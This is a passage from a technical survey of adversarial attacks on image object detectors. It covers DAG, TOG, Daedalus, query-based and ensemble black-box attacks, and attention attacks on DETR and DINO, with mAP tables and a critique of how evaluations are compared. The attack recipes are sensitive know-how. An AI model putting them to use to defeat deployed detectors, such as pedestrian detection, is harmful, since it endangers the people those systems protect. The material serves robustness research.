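Faster R-CNN is also harder to attack than a classifier because changing the image changes which regions it proposes. The attack may get every box on its list misclassified while the detector proposes new boxes nearby and classifies them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU threshold for discarding overlapping proposals from 0.70 to 0.90 during the attack, which increased the number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any new box is then only a few pixels from one that the detector already misclassifies.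 If DAG succeeds on every box on its list but mAP stays high, the list is probably too short.

The table gives mAP on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The first two detectors are Faster R-CNN with different backbones, and the third is R-FCN, another two-stage detector.

| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.07% | 72.07% | 78.06% |
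| ZFNet version | 1.95% | 68.17% | 74.68% |
| VGG-16 version | 58.58% | 3.36% | 72.78% |
| Sum of both perturbations | 2.13% | 4.28% | 67.25% |

A DAG perturbation nearly disables the detector it was computed on but barely affects detectors with other backbones. A shared backbone seems to matter more for transfer than a shared task. In a separate test, perturbations from a segmentation network with a VGG-16 backbone lowered the mAP of a VGG-16 detector from 68.88% to 56.33%, while those from a ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63%.

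Adding the two perturbations improved transfer to R-FCN. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the sum, mAP returned to 77.71%, so noise of that size isn't enough to cause the drop. But the sum is larger than either perturbation alone, and they did not test a perturbation of that size from a single network.

DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It stops as soon as the boxes it targets are misclassified, and the root-mean-square change per pixel was only about 0.4 to 0.7 levels out of 255. An evaluator therefore needs a different attack to test a robustness claim at a stated ε.

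### Choosing the mistake: TOG

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, ran PGD on the detector's own training loss. For YOLOv3, this loss adds up errors in each box's position, its class and its objectness, the estimated probability that it contains any object at all. By changing the list of "correct" objects in the loss, the attacker can choose the kind of mistake:

- **Vanishing.** Make the list empty and lower the loss. The only remaining term pushes the objectness of every box towards 0.
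- **Fabrication.** Keep the original detections on the list and *raise* the loss. Since nearly all of the candidates are empty, this mostly pushes empty boxes towards an objectness of 1.
- **Mislabelling.** Keep the boxes, give each a wrong class, and lower the loss.

Chow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten steps of about 2/255. In the mislabelling column, the target is the class to which the detector assigned the lowest probability.

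| Detector and data | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43% | 0.31% | 1.41% | 1.73% | 14.16% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09% | 5.58% | 7.34% | 0.78% | 31.80% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83% | 9.90% | 8.34% | 0.77% | 46.17% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89% | 0.51% | 5.89% | 0.90% | 12.73% |

The mAP is low whether an attack makes the detector miss objects, report many false boxes or mislabel what it finds. A low mAP therefore does not show which failure occurred, or whether mislabelled objects received the labels the attacker chose. Evaluators should separately count missed objects, false boxes and objects given the attacker's chosen label.

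The last column is for a single perturbation that makes the detector miss the objects in any image. Chow and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack because applying it takes about a thousandth of a second and requires no access to the detector. But they trained it on 12,800 images using the same detector's gradients, so it is best understood as a white-box attack with the computation done in advance.

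TOG is a sensible first test of a one-stage detector at a fixed ε. The evaluator should run all three versions, because which one is strongest depends on the detector. Mislabelling did the most damage to the SSD detectors, and vanishing did the most to YOLOv3.

### Breaking non-maximum suppression: Daedalus

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, aimed at the step that removes duplicates. Non-maximum suppression discards a box only if it overlaps a more confident one, so their attack makes the boxes too small to overlap. For each candidate in the chosen classes, it lowers

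(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term keeps the candidate's confidence high enough to avoid rejection, and the second shrinks its box. Thousands of tiny, high-confidence boxes then survive. The attack works on the candidates before non-maximum suppression, so it doesn't need a derivative of that step. It limits the size of the perturbation in the same way as the Carlini–Wagner attack.

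Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the IoU of every pair of boxes directly. That took about 40 minutes per image, compared with 22 for the simpler formula, and succeeded less often at high values of the strength setting γ, the fraction by which the attack must reduce its loss. Even at γ = 0.1, at least 90% of YOLOv3's output boxes were false, rising to 99.9% at high settings. The mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero once γ exceeded 0.2. These results come from only 10 to 100 images per setting.

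The perturbations aren't always small. The published distortions for the ℓ2 version of Daedalus reach about 25,860. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change to a 416×416 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of at most about 721, so the published figures are probably squared lengths. If so, the average change is about 4 levels out of 255 per value at γ = 0.1 and 15 at γ = 0.7. Daedalus is useful for testing whether a system can cope with many false boxes, but it doesn't suit DETR and similar detectors, which have no suppression step.

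### Attacking a detector without its gradients

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained a generator network to produce perturbations. Its two main losses were DAG's loss on Faster R-CNN and a loss that pushed the backbone's features towards a fixed random pattern wherever there was likely to be an object. Once trained, the generator took 0.01 seconds per image, which is fast enough for video, while DAG took 9.3 seconds. Both attacks reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 70% to 5%. On SSD300, which neither attack had used, the generator reduced mAP from 68% to 20%, while DAG reduced it only to 64%.

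The apparently strong transfer between these two designs is weak evidence about detectors with other backbones. Wei and colleagues note that both detectors can use VGG-16 as their backbone, and the feature loss attacks VGG-16 directly.

An attacker who can query the detector sees only the boxes that survive suppression, with one score each. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, adapted the Square Attack to this setting. Their version places squares only around the boxes that the detector reports, and starts by changing four squares per query. It also reverses the sign of the perturbation in half of each square. The aim is to break up the region so that a slightly different box doesn't replace the one just removed. The table gives mAP on 100 COCO images at ε = 0.05, with about 4,000 queries per image:

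| Detector | No attack | NES | Square Attack | Parallel Rectangle Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51% | 49% | 28% | 21% |
| ATSS | 54% | 52% | 23% | 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 45% | 41% | 25% | 24% |
| FCOS | 54% | 53% | 21% | 23% |

The new attack is slightly worse than the Square Attack on FCOS and clearly better only on Faster R-CNN, where most of its gain comes from placing the squares well and changing several at once. Adding the sign reversal lowered mAP only from 22% to 21%.

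All these figures overstate the detectors' robustness. A gradient attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to about 1%. Perturbations computed on FCOS reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 16%, while querying YOLOv3 itself reduced it only to 24%. The query attacks used an average of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 queries, close to the limit, so most had probably not finished.

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, needed far fewer queries because they began with surrogate models. Weighting the surrogates' losses equally suits classifiers, which all use cross-entropy, but detectors use different losses, and YOLOv3's was nearly 60 times larger than Faster R-CNN's. An attack on the unweighted sum fooled YOLOv3 but had little effect on Faster R-CNN. Cai and colleagues therefore multiplied each loss by the ratio of the average loss to that loss. If the losses start at 60 and 1,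 for example, both weighted losses start at the average, 30.5.

They then adjusted the weights for each target. The attack changes one surrogate's weight, computes a new perturbation, submits it and keeps the change if the target moves closer to the intended mistake. The goal was to turn one object into a class that the detector had not found in the image. These are the success rates on 500 VOC images at ε = 10/255, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates:

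| Weights | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Balanced | 30.9% | 33.4% | 27.2% | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| Balanced, then adjusted with up to 5 queries | 53.2% | 56.6% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 29.0% |

At ε = 30/255, the figures in the last row rise to between 58.8% and 83.0%. The test for success is lenient, since it requires an IoU of only 0.3 with the original object and allows the correct label to remain. Even so, balancing gives a large gain and needs no queries, so any ensemble attack on detectors should include it. DETR was the hardest target, perhaps because neither surrogate was a transformer.

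### Current detectors under attack

Transformer detectors are no more robust when the attacker has their gradients. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked the encoder, where attention weights set how much information each location in the image gathers from other locations. Their attack uses PGD to push the raw attention scores at locations inside detected objects towards a fixed, useless pattern, such as equal scores everywhere. It doesn't use the detection loss.

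They compared it with AFOG, a 2025 attack that raises the detection loss and learns where to concentrate the perturbation. Both attacks used ε = 8/255 and ten steps on the 5,000 COCO validation images. DINO is a later variant of DETR in which each location attends to only a few others.

| Detector and backbone | No attack | AFOG | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 0.97% |
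| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5% | 5.2% | 0.93% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 5.3% | 4.18% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4% | 3.9% | 3.98% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 4.73% |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9% | 7.3% | 5.75% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5% | 7.3% | 4.12% |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 11.56% |

The attention attack is much stronger on DETR, but its lead on several DINO models is small. Jayasundara and colleagues also report 1.44% for the Swin-L model, using the best of four patterns they tried. That is a better estimate of the model's robustness, but their attack had more attempts than AFOG. Attacking values before the softmax helps, as Carlini and Wagner found with class scores. On DETR with ResNet-50, the same attack on the final attention weights, after the softmax, left an mAP of 7.96%.

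Perturbations also transferred between the two designs. Those computed on DETR reduced the ResNet-50 version of DINO from 49.2% to 12.19%. Older attacks computed on other detectors did much less damage, even with twice the budget. The generator attack of Wei and colleagues, for example, left DETR at 28.5% and DINO with Swin-L at 50.7%.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers many more models, attacking 61 detectors with PGD and the basic iterative method. It found at most a weak link between a detector's accuracy on clean images and its robustness. Transformer backbones had only a slight advantage over convolutional ones, and larger models were moderately more robust. The benchmark used 20-step attacks, none of them designed for detectors, and left out some of the most accurate models because attacking them took too much computation. Its results are more useful for comparing designs than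 for estimating any one design's robustness.

Adversarial training helps detectors too, but *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that it was essential to adversarially pretrain the backbone on the larger classification dataset. According to the paper, earlier methods started with an ordinary pretrained backbone and used adversarial training only on the detection data. The finding fits DAG's transfer results, which also point to the backbone as the main weakness.

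*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet, a defence similar to adversarial training, made a Faster R-CNN more robust to PGD. The paper's own defence compares the detector's boxes with the output of a segmentation model. It flagged every adversarial image, but the attack targeted only the detector, and an attacker who targets both models might do much better. Printed patches are a separate threat because they can change the pixels in a small visible area by any amount and must still work when photographed. The gains against patches and textures in *PBCAT* (2025) therefore don't establish robustness to whole-image perturbations.

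### Why the figures are hard to compare

The choice of threshold alone can change how strong an attack looks. On Faster R-CNN, Parallel Rectangle Flip cut COCO's main score from 51% to 21%, a relative loss of 59%. On the same images, mAP50 fell from 72% to 42%, a relative loss of 42%.

A lower mAP can also exaggerate the practical harm, as *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out. Suppose an attack shifts the box around a pedestrian so that its IoU drops from 0.55 to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, this counts as one missed object and one false detection, although the box would still alert a car to the pedestrian. Extra boxes around an already detected object lower the score in the same way.

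Other measures can also hide errors. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) reports the number of boxes after the attack divided by the number of real ones. A ratio of 0 means that no boxes remain, and a ratio above 1 means that the detector reported extra boxes. But if half the objects vanish and an equal number of false ones appear, the ratio is 1, the same as if the attack had no effect. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting missed objects and added false ones separately.

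Published comparisons also mix unlike attacks. Jayasundara and colleagues' table of earlier results includes perturbation budgets from 0.031 to 0.078 and iteration counts from ten to more than 3,000. It lists DETR at 34.9% mAP under the ensemble attack of Cai and colleagues. In Cai and colleagues' main tests, that attack changed one object per image, so mAP would drop little even if the attack always succeeded.

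Image size also matters. In the TOG results, SSD512 kept more of its mAP than SSD300 under both vanishing and universal attacks, but the two models differ in more than input size. A report should state the image size at which the attacker added the perturbation and whether the detector then resized the image, since resizing can blur the perturbation.

Finally, evaluators can't combine attacks on detectors exactly as they do for classifiers. AutoAttack requires a yes-or-no result for each image, but mAP is computed from a ranking of detections across all images and doesn't provide one. Evaluators can instead choose a per-image measure in advance, such as the number of objects missed at the application's confidence threshold. For each image, they then keep the perturbation that does the most damage by that measure, and they compute mAP once on the resulting set.
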